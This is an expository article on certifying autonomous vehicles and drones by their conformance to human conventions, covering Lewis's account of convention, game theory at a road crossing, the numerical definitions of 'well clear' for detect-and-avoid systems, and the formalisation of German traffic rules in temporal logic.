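# Certifying autonomous systems by their conformance to existing human conventions

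## Conventions, conformance and certification

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes its own decisions and acts on them without human supervision. Self-driving cars, uncrewed aircraft, trading programs and software agents all fit this definition to some degree. In many fields, such a system needs an authority's approval before anyone may use it. Its makers can argue for approval in part by showing that it follows rules people already use, such as traffic law on the road, right-of-way in the air and at sea, and market rules on an exchange. Many of these rules are conventions, a term philosophers have defined fairly exactly. Conformance is behaviour that matches a stated convention, whatever the outcome. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a system meets the requirements for use. How much conformance should count toward certification is disputed, and the dispute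 is partly about what a convention is.

### What makes a rule a convention

The American philosopher David Lewis set out an account of convention in his book *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it as arguably still the received view. Lewis started from coordination problems, in which people benefit from coordinating their actions, can do so in more than one way, and choose between those ways only by what they expect of one another. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right if everyone picks the same side. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, retell another of his examples, a telephone call that drops. If both people redial at once, the connection fails, and if both wait, nothing happens. In Oberlin, when Lewis was growing up there, the original caller called back.

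A convention is a settled solution to a recurring problem of this sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's definition in five clauses. In paraphrase, a pattern of behaviour is a convention in a group when:

- everyone follows it;
- everyone expects the others to follow it;
- they have roughly the same preferences about how things could turn out;
- each wants everyone to follow it, provided that all the others, or all but one, do;
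- a rival pattern exists, incompatible with the first, that each would have wanted everyone to follow on the same terms.

All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. The fourth clause explains why conventions need little enforcement, because a driver who expects everyone else to keep right has her own reasons to do the same. The fifth explains the sense in which conventions are arbitrary. Lewis finally settled on a looser version that allows occasional exceptions, which is the one needed for real roads.

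A law need not be a convention in Lewis's sense, since a legislature can pass a traffic rule that hardly anyone obeys, and drivers also keep conventions that no statute mentions. A machine that follows the written rule in a town where drivers follow a different one acts lawfully but surprises other drivers. Some philosophers think Lewis tied conventions too closely to actual behaviour. Margaret Gilbert's counterexample is a social circle with a convention of sending thank-you notes that few members still honour. She may well be right about etiquette, but what people actually do matters more to someone deciding whether a machine can safely rely on a rule.

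Technical standards and habits are easier to distinguish from conventions. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi et al., 2020) defines a standard as a document, usually written by an expert panel, that gives guidance on how to prove compliance. People who encounter the product on the street don't need to know the standard, though engineers do. Eating and sleeping are regular habits, but nobody eats or sleeps because others do.

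Lepore and Stone give the example of honeybees, which dance to signal where nectar is. A different dance might have worked as well, but an individual bee may have little choice about which one she performs, so Lewis's account of convention does not seem to fit. By the same reasoning, a car with a fixed instruction to yield to traffic from the right conforms to a convention without being a party to it. The human driver coming the other way is a party to it, and she formed her expectations by watching other humans.

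### Two vehicles at a crossing

Suppose two vehicles, A and B, reach a crossing at the same moment, and each can go or yield. The table shows illustrative figures for each vehicle's value for each result, with A's first.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −100, −100 | 3, 2 |
| A yields | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Two results are stable: A goes and B yields, or B goes and A yields. In either case, neither vehicle would gain by changing its action alone. Game theorists call such a result a Nash equilibrium. The difficulty is that nothing in the table favours one over the other.

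Without a rule, the only stable policy that treats the vehicles alike is for each to go with a small probability *q*. The expected payoff is 3 − 103*q* for going and 1 + *q* for yielding, and the two are equal when *q* is 1/52, or about 2%. Both vehicles then wait in about 96% of encounters and still collide in about one in 2,700. Each vehicle's average payoff is about 1.02.

With a right-of-way rule, for instance that the vehicle on the right goes first, one vehicle gets 3 and the other gets 2. A driver who has priority half the time averages 2.5, and even a driver who always had to yield would get 2, nearly double what she got without the rule. The gain comes from a fact that both drivers can see and act on. Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf treat conventions in general as arrangements of this kind, called correlated equilibria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their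 approach with the example of a traffic signal.

Once one driver yields at the crossing, neither wants the other to act differently. Even the yielding driver wants the other to go, because a payoff of 2 is better than 1. Not every stable rule has this property. In the Hawk-Dove game, where two parties contest one item, "whoever holds it keeps it" can become a stable practice, but the loser would still prefer the holder to back down.

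How far should the vehicle with priority rely on the rule? Let *p* be the probability that the other vehicle yields as it should. Going is worth 3*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is 103*p* − 100. Yielding is worth *p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 − *p*. Going is the better choice only if

103*p* − 100 > 2 − *p*, that is, *p* > 102/104, or about 98.1%.

If one driver in fifty ignored the rule, the vehicle with priority would do better to yield. The compliance rate above which it should go falls to about 86% if a collision is scored at −10, and rises to 99.8% at −1,000. The vehicle that ought to yield has a much easier decision, because yielding is right for it whenever the other has more than about a 2% chance of going. Almost all the danger therefore comes from relying on other drivers to follow the rule.

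The probability *p* also depends on the particular encounter. A car that is visibly braking is far more likely to yield than the average car, and one speeding up is far less likely to. A machine that can detect these signs can use the rule even where average compliance is too low, and can hold back when a particular driver is plainly not going to stop.

### Certification, type approval and the safety case

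Fisher and colleagues describe certification as an independent body determining that a system complies with the regulations, and call it a legal assessment more than a scientific one. Certifying bodies examine different things in different sectors. Borson and Xu (2022), in *A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems*, compared aircraft, motor vehicles and medical devices. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues one certificate for an aircraft's design, another for the manufacturing process and a third for the individual aircraft, and it licenses the pilot separately.

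European car makers need type approval, which means a national authority must certify a car's design before the car goes on sale. The approval covers every vehicle built to that design. American car makers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, without prior government approval. For automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out a type-approval procedure for the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while the system is active.

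A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a maker submits to the authority to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers often write it as a tree of claims. For example, "the vehicle handles unsignalled crossings safely" might rest on "it recognises which vehicle has priority" and "it detects a driver who is not going to stop", with test results under each. Conformance to a right-of-way rule can be one claim in the tree, but it cannot support the top claim alone, because the vehicle must also detect drivers who break the rule.

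The safety case is now central to the international rules for cars. A UN vehicle forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, contrasts the safety-case approach with a single bright-line performance figure. According to GlobalAutoRegs' record of the forum's March session, Japan's representative said that the drafts relied less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must still demonstrate compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and road trials. They must also meet the standard of a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected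 Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026).

### Judging behaviour and judging outcomes

An assessor can judge a vehicle's behaviour, by checking whether it gave way when it should have, or its outcomes, by counting how often it crashes. Borson and Xu describe a related distinction that regulators make between prescriptive and performance-based standards. A prescriptive standard specifies the means, such as a particular de-icing system on an aircraft, while a performance-based standard specifies the result, such as a limit on a factory's discharge, and leaves the means open. A right-of-way rule falls somewhere between the two, because it specifies what a vehicle must do when it meets another but leaves the choice of sensors and software entirely to the manufacturer.

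Behaviour is easier to test than outcomes, because a single encounter can settle whether the vehicle followed the rule. Crashes are rare, so measuring outcomes takes a great deal of driving. Even zero crashes in two million miles is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 1.5 per million miles. London and Danks add, in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, that a count of accident-free miles doesn't show where the vehicle drove or what it met there, so many of those miles may have been easy.

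A behaviour test can pass a dangerous vehicle, because a car that takes its priority in front of a lorry with failed brakes has followed the rule. Outcome tests can also miss failures. In the crossing example, a vehicle that always yields never causes the −100 outcome, but it blocks the road. Fisher and colleagues give a similar example from aviation, in which an automated air traffic controller keeps the sky free of conflicts by grounding every aircraft. Their remedy is to include the expected level of traffic in the specification. The equivalent for a car is to count a failure to go when it has priority as a failure to conform.

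### What conformance offers, and what it takes for granted

Supporters can claim that conformance makes a system predictable to other people. This follows almost directly from Lewis, since drivers who already expect the vehicle on the right to go have nothing new to learn when that vehicle is a machine. Supporters can also claim that people will accept a system that conforms. Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms, and that people reproach and distrust those who break them. A machine that follows the rules should therefore attract less reproach and distrust, which is a plausible inference but one that only studies of real people can confirm. Acceptance matters because the public often sees autonomous systems as riskier than the accident figures warrant, as Xu and Borson noted in *The Future of Legal and Ethical Regulations for Autonomous Robotics* (2018).

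The third claim is that regulators already have a standard, so they don't need to invent one. Fisher and colleagues partly agree. For jobs that now require a licence, they suggest working out what the licensing process assesses and how to assess the same thing in software. Tests designed for people can't always be applied directly to software. A written exam is a fair test of a person because people have limited memory and must reason about the subject, but a program could store every answer and still be unable to apply any of them.

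The main worry is that people wrote these rules for other people, and took human senses, judgement and accountability for granted. Fisher and colleagues point out that no rule requires a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft still has both wings, because any pilot would notice. Pilots also notice that something is wrong from sounds and vibrations that no simulator reproduced. Authorities assume that a pilot wants to live and so will not crash on purpose. Nobody tests human applicants for any of this, so requirements copied from the human rules will leave it out.

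Accountability is harder to specify as a requirement. Human drivers follow conventions partly because they could face a fine, a lawsuit or an angry stranger. These prospects can't deter a vehicle's software, so they have to influence the company behind it, which they do later and less directly.

### Existing rules or new methods

In their 2018 paper, Xu and Borson argued with little qualification that each sector's existing framework is the best means of regulating autonomy within it. They saw autonomy as a continuation of what engineers already build, noting that a stoplight that responds to pressure sensors is in some sense autonomous. They expected any unified theory of autonomy regulation to fail because tolerance for risk varies by sector. People put up with failures in a phone that they would never accept in a nuclear power plant.

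By 2022 Borson and Xu had turned this into something closer to a forecast. They expected regulators to build on what they have, even where the result is not the best available, because a new approach requires money, training and persuasion. Their example was fail-safe requirements. The FAA would probably make a performance requirement part of type certification, for example that a drone carries out a predetermined action when it loses its link to the operator. The US Department of Transportation might instead require several types of sensor and let manufacturers certify themselves. California already requires manufacturers to describe how a vehicle reacts outside the conditions it was designed for. An engineer building one fail-safe system would therefore face three quite different obligations.

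Borson and Xu also conceded that the approach works poorly for technology with no close precedent, and that regulators may insist on a human operator simply because the old rules presuppose one.

Fisher and colleagues reply that certification needs new methods as well. Current standards are written in natural language, which humans must interpret and no tool can reliably translate into a form a computer can check. Current practice also often assumes that hazards are finite, can be identified in advance, and stay the same for the life of the system. That assumption fails for machines that learn or work in open environments. Fisher and colleagues propose dividing a system's decisions into reactions, such as an autopilot's adjustments; rules, such as the rules of the air; and principles, such as airmanship, for situations the rules do not cover. Engineers could then verify each layer with methods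 suited to it.

London and Danks raise a more fundamental objection. Authorities approve a car for well-defined conditions and license a driver after a simple test, assuming that a human who passes can handle other situations. An automated vehicle is both car and driver, and in 2018 they found no regulatory system that could assess whether it could recognise what situation it was in. They proposed approving vehicles in stages, as is done with new drugs, starting with simulation and controlled tests, then trials that expose the vehicle to chosen conditions, and finally closely monitored use.

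The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. Fisher and colleagues keep human rules as a layer of their framework, and Borson and Xu accept that autonomous functions need some special requirements. The UN decision of 2026 partly supports each position. An existing vehicle forum made the rules and amended roughly 90 regulations so that they still apply to vehicles with no driver controls, much as Borson and Xu would have predicted. But the evidence the new rules require, including audited safety management and continuous monitoring after deployment, looks more like what the critics asked for.

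### The order of work

Certifying a system this way starts with choosing a convention, which includes finding out whether people actually follow it. The convention must then be translated into terms a machine can apply and an assessor can check. Exceptions have to be settled before testing, because assessors cannot score a vehicle that crosses a solid line to avoid a child until someone has decided whether it should. After the tests, researchers have to observe people around the system, since predictability and acceptance depend on them as much as on the machine. Monitoring in service then reveals situations that nobody foresaw, some of which require a change to the system and others a revision of the convention.

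Certification by conformance looks most promising where humans and machines share a road, airspace, sea or market, and the humans already hold the expectations the machine has to meet. Machines that deal only with one another might coordinate better by exchanging messages. It also helps if the rule is precise enough that two assessors watching the same encounter would agree on whether the system conformed. Human compliance has to be high. At a crossing where nine drivers in ten yield, a machine that always took its priority would average −7.3 per encounter, against 1.1 if it always gave way.

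## Turning a pilot's judgement into numbers

Pilots use a right-of-way convention similar to the one at a road crossing. The convention doesn't define one of its central terms, which makes it hard to show that an uncrewed aircraft conforms to it. Engineers have since defined the term using distances and times that a computer can check. These numbers serve the same purpose as the pilot's judgement but do not always match it.

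### The rule for human pilots

The US version of the convention is section 91.113 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 91.113). In the July 2026 text of eCFR's *Right-of-way rules*, when two aircraft of the same category converge at about the same altitude, the one on the other's right has priority. Pilots who meet head-on, or nearly so, must both turn right. An aircraft being overtaken has priority, and the overtaking pilot must turn right to pass. Other clauses give priority to aircraft in distress, landing aircraft, and less manoeuvrable craft such as balloons and gliders.

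The section also requires everyone operating an aircraft, whoever has priority, to keep watch whenever the weather permits so as to "see and avoid" others. A pilot who has to give way to another aircraft "may not pass over, under, or ahead of it unless well clear". The regulation gives no distance for "well clear".

In *En Route Detect and Avoid Well Clear in Terminal Area Landing Pattern*, Trujillo, Jack and Tsakpinis describe the vagueness of "well clear" as intentional, because it lets the pilot in command decide what separation is safe in each encounter. That works for a person who can weigh the other aircraft's speed, heading and likely intentions. An uncrewed aircraft relies instead on detect and avoid, the sensors and software that replace the pilot's lookout. The software needs a threshold to compare its measurements with, and an assessor needs one to decide whether the aircraft failed.

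### How well pilots see and avoid

The convention depends on pilots seeing each other, and they often don't. An aircraft on a collision course stays at the same point in the windscreen, so no movement draws the eye to it. Its apparent size doubles only when the distance halves, so most of the growth comes in the last few seconds.

In 1991, J. W. Andrews of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, reported flight tests of how well pilots spot other aircraft. Pilots who had no warning of a second aircraft spotted it in 36 of 64 encounters, at a median distance of 0.99 nautical miles. Two aircraft closing at 300 knots would cover that distance in about 12 seconds. FAA guidance allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot to recognise the danger, decide what to do and get the aircraft to respond.

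A machine that matched this performance would miss more than four aircraft in ten. Human practice is therefore a poor target for detect-and-avoid systems, even though it is good enough for human pilots to earn a licence. The engineers who defined "well clear" started from the rule's purpose, which is to keep the risk of collision low.

### From collision risk to a boundary

In 2009, an FAA-sponsored workshop defined aircraft as "well clear" if they stayed far enough apart that neither had to begin a collision-avoidance manoeuvre. Weibel, Edwards and Fernandes (2011), in *Establishing a Risk-Based Separation Standard for Unmanned Aircraft Self Separation*, objected that this boundary would move whenever the collision-avoidance equipment changed. They proposed treating "well clear" as a separation standard, meaning the minimum spacing that keeps the risk of collision acceptable. Researchers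 could then use simulation to answer a question that had been about pilots' judgement.

Their starting point was an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft fly when they come near each other. Lincoln Laboratory had built it from a year of US radar data on aircraft flying under visual flight rules, where pilots rather than controllers are responsible for separation. The researchers then worked as follows:

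1. They generated ten million pairs of flight paths from the model, with the second aircraft starting on the surface of an imaginary cylinder, 3 nautical miles in radius, around the first.
2. They ran each pair forward with neither aircraft trying to avoid the other.
3. They recorded every near mid-air collision, which they defined as a pass within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically.
4. For each position of the second aircraft relative to the first, they calculated the share of flight paths through that position that ended in a near mid-air collision.
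5. They joined the positions of equal risk into contours, like the height lines on a map.

An encounter with an aircraft 4,000 ft directly ahead at the same altitude had a 10% chance of ending in a near mid-air collision. The contour for a 5% chance reached about 8,000 ft ahead but only 3,000 ft to the sides and rear, because head-on traffic closes fastest. Weibel and colleagues proposed this contour as a preliminary boundary, with a vertical limit of 300 ft.

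Weibel and colleagues used a 5% risk because it was the lowest that their computing time allowed them to map properly, and they left the choice of an acceptable risk to later work. Their simulation had no pilots and so no avoidance, which made sense because the boundary was meant to mark the point at which a pilot would start to manoeuvre. But they assumed that pilots act on a perceived risk of collision, and did not measure when pilots actually act.

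### The agreed definition

A government research panel took up the problem and sent its recommendation to Special Committee 228 (SC-228) of RTCA, a US body in which industry and government write aviation standards together. *Characteristics of a Well Clear Definition and Alerting Criteria* (Johnson, Mueller and Santiago, 2015) compared three of the candidates. One used a horizontal threshold of 6,000 ft. The other two used 4,000 ft and differed only in their vertical thresholds, 700 ft and 450 ft. The panel had tuned the first candidate and the 700 ft version so that about 1.5% of violations would end in a near mid-air collision if nobody took avoiding action.

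The committee chose thresholds of 4,000 ft horizontally and 450 ft vertically. *Detect-and-Avoid Alerting Performance for High-Speed UAS and Non-Cooperative Aircraft* (Cone, Wu and Lee) explains that the vertical figure came from existing practice. Below 10,000 ft, aircraft may generally pass with 500 ft between them vertically, so a threshold of 500 ft or more could have triggered alerts against traffic already regarded as properly separated. *Low C-SWaP Detect and Avoid* (Serres, 2019) gives the required risk as below 5% and the result as 2.2%. The smaller vertical threshold probably accounts for the rise from 1.5%, since an aircraft that crosses a tighter boundary is already closer to a collision.

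Hardy, Jack and Hoffler, in *Sensitivity Analysis of Detect and Avoid Well Clear Parameter Variations*, set out the definition mathematically. An uncrewed aircraft loses well clear when all three of these conditions hold at once:

- the predicted horizontal miss distance is 4,000 ft or less;
- the vertical separation is 450 ft or less;
- the modified time to closest approach, called modified tau, is between 0 and 35 seconds.

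The miss distance is the horizontal gap at the closest point, assuming that both aircraft keep their present course and speed. Let *dx* and *dy* be the other aircraft's horizontal position relative to the uncrewed one, and *vx* and *vy* its relative velocity. The time to closest approach is

*t* = −(*dx*·*vx* + *dy*·*vy*) / (*vx*² + *vy*²),

or zero if the aircraft are already moving apart. The predicted miss distance is then

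√[(*dx* + *vx*·*t*)² + (*dy* + *vy*·*t*)²].

Vertical separation needs no prediction, because it is simply the present difference in altitude. Modified tau is

(*r*² − *D*²) / (*r*·*c*),

where *r* is the present horizontal distance, *c* is the speed at which that distance is shrinking, and *D* is 4,000 ft. Once *r* falls to 4,000 ft or less, modified tau counts as zero.

The simpler measure, *r*/*c*, fails when aircraft close slowly. Suppose one aircraft is overtaking another at 20 knots, or about 34 ft/s. *r*/*c* would not fall to 35 seconds until the gap was about 1,200 ft, and a sudden turn at that distance would leave very little time. The modified measure reaches 35 seconds at about 4,600 ft.

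For a fast encounter, take two aircraft at the same altitude, flying straight at each other with a closing speed of 300 knots, or 506 ft/s. The predicted miss distance and the vertical separation are both zero, so only modified tau matters. Setting it to 35 seconds gives

*r*² − (35 × 506)*r* − 4,000² = 0,

and the positive solution is about 18,570 ft, or 3.1 nautical miles. The aircraft cross the boundary about 37 seconds before they would collide. If their tracks were parallel and 5,000 ft apart, they would remain well clear throughout, because the predicted miss distance would never fall to 4,000 ft.

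### Why the boundary shrank

The committee set the boundary as high as 35 seconds in large part because of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which many larger aircraft carry and which commands a climb or descent when a collision is close. Cone and colleagues explain that the committee wanted detect-and-avoid alerts to come before TCAS commands, so that a remote pilot would not receive an instruction to climb from one system and to descend from the other. Contradictory instructions preceded the Überlingen collision of 2002.

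A larger boundary needs a longer-range sensor. The first standard, published in 2017, required a radar that could detect an aircraft the size of a King Air, a twin-engined turboprop, at 6.7 nautical miles. Serres puts the weight of such a radar at more than 50 lb, too much for many mid-sized drones. The radar is needed to find aircraft that don't broadcast their position, which Cone and colleagues estimate at roughly 15% of traffic under visual flight rules. TCAS can't detect those aircraft, so they can't cause the conflicts with TCAS commands that were the main reason for the larger boundary.

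In *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft*, Chen, Gill and colleagues tested four smaller boundaries against the original. They simulated a million encounters between a small, slow drone and an aircraft that was not broadcasting, and another million with larger drones. Their main measure was the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision when the drone uses detect and avoid, divided by the probability when it does not.

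The small drones had risk ratios between 0.016 and 0.028, depending on the boundary, so the system prevented at least 97% of near mid-air collisions. The differences between boundaries were not statistically significant, and the original, much larger boundary did no better than the rest. Most of the remaining risk came from encounters in which one aircraft turned, climbed or descended in the last 30 seconds, and no boundary gives much protection against such late manoeuvres.

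SC-228 chose a cylinder with a radius of 2,200 ft, extending 450 ft above and below the drone, with no time component. In the head-on example, the aircraft now cross the boundary only about 4 seconds before closest approach. Because crossing the boundary counts as a failure, alerts come well before it so that the drone can act in time.

The safety results depend on generous assumptions, especially that the small drone's sensors were perfect and had unlimited range. When Chen and colleagues cut the range to 2 nautical miles, the risk of a near mid-air collision hardly changed for the 2,200 ft cylinder, but the drone lost well clear noticeably more often. At 270 knots, the highest closing speed in those simulations, that range leaves about 22 seconds between detection and the cylinder's boundary.

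The larger drones did worse, with risk ratios about five times as high, mainly because their simulated radar could not detect aircraft behind them. The slowest of them had a ratio of 0.15, and Chen and colleagues cite a MITRE study that found 0.22 for similar aircraft once it included sensor errors. Under the right-of-way rule, a pilot coming up from behind must keep clear, so the drone's blind area is dangerous when that pilot fails to see the drone. Andrews's tests suggest that this would happen often.

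### Where pilots put the boundary

None of this established what human pilots mean by "well clear". Ott (2014), in *Well Clear*, tested this with 34 pilots, half of them airline or commercial pilots and half general aviation pilots. In each of 64 trials, the pilot watched a traffic display as another aircraft approached on a collision course from one of eight directions, and clicked a mouse when it no longer seemed well clear. The trials varied in speed, traffic level and type of intruding aircraft.

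On average, the pilots placed the boundary 35,701 ft ahead, or 38 seconds before closest approach, and 15,559 ft directly behind, or 149 seconds before closest approach. Ott concluded that pilots probably think in terms of time for traffic ahead and distance for traffic behind. An earlier experiment with photographs of a cockpit display, *Threat perception while viewing single intruder conflicts on a cockpit display*, also found that time to minimum separation was the main influence on how threatening pilots found another aircraft.

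The committee's original 35-second definition seems to match the judgement of Ott's pilots quite well for traffic ahead and poorly for traffic behind. Dividing the average distance by the average time gives a closing speed of about 940 ft/s for traffic ahead. At that speed, the definition puts the boundary at about 33,400 ft, within 7% of where the pilots put it. For traffic behind, the same calculation puts it at about 6,200 ft, but the pilots wanted two and a half times that distance. The comparison is rough because it uses averages, particularly for traffic behind, where closing speeds were low.

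The 2,200 ft cylinder does not match the pilots' average in any direction, and its edge ahead of the aircraft is only about one-sixteenth as far away. Chen and colleagues chose between candidates based on safety, alert timing and sensor range, and left controllers' responses and pilots' acceptance for later study.

Ott's pilots had no outside view and no aircraft to fly, and the display showed them traffic almost 6 nautical miles away. In Andrews's tests, pilots looking outside typically found the other aircraft at about 1 nautical mile, if they found it at all. What pilots want when they can see all the traffic is very different from what they achieve in flight, and a designer who wants to copy the convention has to choose between the two.

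The original number therefore only partly copies a pilot's judgement, and the smaller one is a substitute for it that serves the same purpose. The substitution is defensible on safety grounds, but it weakens the claim that conformance makes the drone predictable, because other pilots form their expectations from what they see the drone do. They will be comfortable with a small boundary only if the drone turns away long before reaching it.

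A rule reduced to a number can fail near airports because the number leaves out the situation. Trujillo and colleagues simulated a drone making a straight approach to a runway while another aircraft flew the standard landing pattern. Many pilots fly the downwind leg, the stretch parallel to the runway, within 4,000 ft of its centreline. Under the en-route definition, these aircraft counted as hazards although they were flying normally. The drone could receive an alert calling for a manoeuvre as far as 8.55 nautical miles from the runway, and might have to abandon its landing unnecessarily. A human pilot would know that the other aircraft was about to turn and join the queue to land.

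### How the software uses the boundary

DAIDALUS, short for Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems, is the reference software that SC-228 used to validate its standard. It projects both aircraft forward from their present positions and velocities and checks whether the other one will enter a protected zone. For safety, the zone's horizontal radius is about 1.52 times the well-clear threshold. The alerts come in three levels:

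- A preventive alert warns the remote pilot not to climb or descend into traffic.
- A corrective alert comes when entry into the zone is 60 seconds away or less. The pilot has to manoeuvre but has time to agree it with air traffic control.
- A warning alert comes at 30 seconds or less, and the pilot should manoeuvre at once.

DAIDALUS also displays the headings and altitudes that would avoid the conflict.

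The head-on example looks less alarming with these alerts included. For the 2,200 ft cylinder, the protected zone has a radius of about 3,340 ft. The warning comes at about 18,500 ft, almost exactly at the original boundary, 30 seconds before the other aircraft reaches the zone. The corrective alert comes at about 33,700 ft, or 5.5 nautical miles, if the sensor can detect aircraft at that range.

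The remote pilot takes up some of this time. In the response model that Chen and colleagues used, a pilot takes 5 seconds to understand a corrective alert and form a plan, 11 seconds to agree the plan with a controller and 3 seconds to enter the command. In those 19 seconds, aircraft closing at 506 ft/s get another 9,600 ft closer before the drone begins to turn.

These calculations do not depend on which aircraft has priority. The regulation applies "well clear" to a pilot who must give way or is overtaking, while the alerts apply it to every encounter, so in practice the drone acts as though it must always yield. This is the cautious choice, as it was for the cars at the crossing, but it could confuse a pilot who expects the drone to hold its course.

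The direction of the turn is a more serious matter. In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, the drone took the smallest suggested change of heading, and turned left if the guidance favoured neither side. The researchers chose left because human operators had tended to turn that way in earlier experiments. But in a head-on meeting the rule requires both pilots to turn right. If the drone turns left and the other pilot correctly turns right, both aircraft move to the same side. This problem could not appear in the tests because the simulated intruders followed preset paths without reacting to the drone. In service, a remote pilot can choose a right turn from the suggested headings, and Weibel and colleagues thought it desirable for such early, gentle manoeuvres to follow the right-of-way rules.

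Putting the priority rules themselves into software is harder than it looks. *A Mathematical Analysis of Air Traffic Priority Rules*, by Narkawicz, Muñoz and Maddalon, calls a set of rules safe if it never gives both aircraft priority. The rule for converging aircraft meets this definition when they are on an exact collision course, because if B is on A's right, A must be on B's left. But two aircraft that are nearly head-on and would narrowly miss can each be on the other's right, so the converging rule would give both priority. The head-on rule prevents this only if the encounter counts as "nearly" head-on, and the regulation gives no angle. Two programmers could choose different angles, and their aircraft could then apply different rules to the same encounter.

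The designers of ACAS Xu, a newer collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, instead modelled an encounter as a series of uncertain steps and assigned a penalty to each bad result, such as a near mid-air collision or an unnecessary alert. A computer worked out in advance which action had the lowest expected penalty in each situation. Weibel and colleagues thought an early form of this method could remove the need for a fixed boundary, because the aircraft could avoid risk directly.

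ACAS Xu handles both staying well clear and last-moment avoidance. When the other aircraft has compatible equipment, the two systems can coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends. This convention between machines serves the same purpose as the right-of-way rules without using them. Following the human rule still matters when the other aircraft has no such equipment, and the designers would have to include it as a cost, for example by penalising left turns in a head-on meeting. An assessor would also find a table of optimised costs harder to check against the regulation than a cylinder.

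### What the standards now accept

Equipment standards set the numbers, while the regulation still relies on the pilot's judgement. RTCA's revised detect-and-avoid standard, DO-365B (2021), has separate definitions for different situations, and the standards body ASTM International has another for smaller drones. The last column of the table shows where each boundary falls in the 300-knot head-on example.

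| Situation | Miss distance | Vertical separation | Modified tau | Boundary crossed at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route, other aircraft broadcasts | 4,000 ft | 450 ft | 35 s | 18,570 ft (37 s) |
| En route, other aircraft does not broadcast | 2,200 ft | 450 ft | none | 2,200 ft (4 s) |
| Near an airport | 1,500 ft | 450 ft | none | 1,500 ft (3 s) |
| Smaller drones (ASTM) | 2,000 ft | 250 ft | none | 2,000 ft (4 s) |

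Having several definitions restores some of the flexibility of the vague term. A pilot adjusts the distance to the situation without thinking about it, but the committees have had to write a new definition for each situation in which the old one failed.

Chen and colleagues describe the numerical standard as an alternative means of complying with the see-and-avoid rules. In October 2017, the FAA issued technical standard orders (its minimum performance standards for equipment) for the first detect-and-avoid systems and their radar. A manufacturer can therefore get approval by showing that its equipment meets the numbers, without proving that a pilot would have judged the distance the same way.

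Small drones come under a different rule, eCFR's *Operation near aircraft; right-of-way rules*, which requires them to yield to all other aircraft and forbids them to pass over, under or ahead of one "unless well clear". Their software therefore doesn't need to work out which aircraft is on the other's right, although a rule proposed by the FAA would give some drones priority in certain encounters. The current rule doesn't put a number on "well clear" either. By 2017 the research panel had produced a working definition for small drones, according to *Safe separation defined*, a report from AOPA, the US pilots' association. An operator who relies on that definition can show that the drone kept a stated distance, but whether that distance was "well clear" in a particular encounter is still a matter of judgement under the regulation.

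## Turning road traffic law into rules a machine can check

Road traffic law has many terms like aviation's "well clear". Drivers must keep a safe distance, wait for a safe gap and take due care, often without a number to go by. As in aviation, the software and the assessor both need numbers, so researchers have rewritten parts of several countries' traffic codes in formal logic that a computer can use to check whether a given stretch of driving complied.

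### From a sentence of law to a formula

A typical rule in the German road traffic regulations (StVO) requires a following distance "large enough that one can stop safely" even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. This translation comes from *SanDRA* (2025), which describes a way to check a language model's driving decisions. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues turned this and other motorway rules into formulas in four steps.

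They began by collecting the legal sources, including the StVO, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (the treaty behind many national codes), court decisions and advice from lawyers. They then restated the rule in more exact German legal terms, but still in ordinary language so that lawyers could check it. In this version, a car must stay far enough behind every vehicle ahead in its lane to avoid a collision even if those vehicles stop suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too small, the car has a fixed time to restore a safe distance, a limit that the sentence in the StVO does not include.

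The third step was to define each term so that a computer can decide whether it is true at a given moment. One vehicle is "in front of" another, for instance, if its rear bumper is further along the lane than the other's front bumper. The safe distance is

*d* = *v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*c*),

where *v* is the following car's speed, *t* its reaction time and *b* its hardest braking, while *u* and *c* are the speed and hardest braking of the vehicle ahead. The first two terms give the distance the following car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the leader needs. Maierhofer and colleagues assumed that the leader can brake harder. If so, two cars that stop without touching can't have touched on the way, and it is enough to compare the stopping points.

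Finally, they combined the terms in temporal logic, which deals with what holds at which times. In words, the formula is:

*At all times*, if another vehicle is in the same lane and in front, and did not begin to cut in within the last 3 seconds, then the gap is greater than *d*.

Some earlier researchers used linear temporal logic, which can express the order of events but not how long they last. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) used it for traffic rules on dual carriageways. Maierhofer and colleagues chose metric temporal logic, which adds the time intervals needed to express the 3-second allowance.

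A program called a monitor can now check recorded driving. At each moment it uses the positions and speeds to calculate which terms are true, then evaluates the formula. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the one ahead has just cut in, leaving a gap of 8 m. With the values Maierhofer and colleagues used, *d* is about 11 m. The monitor reports nothing for 3 seconds, because the cut-in is recent, and then reports a violation at every moment until the following car reacts. Slowing to 29 m/s is enough, because *d* then falls to 7.9 m.

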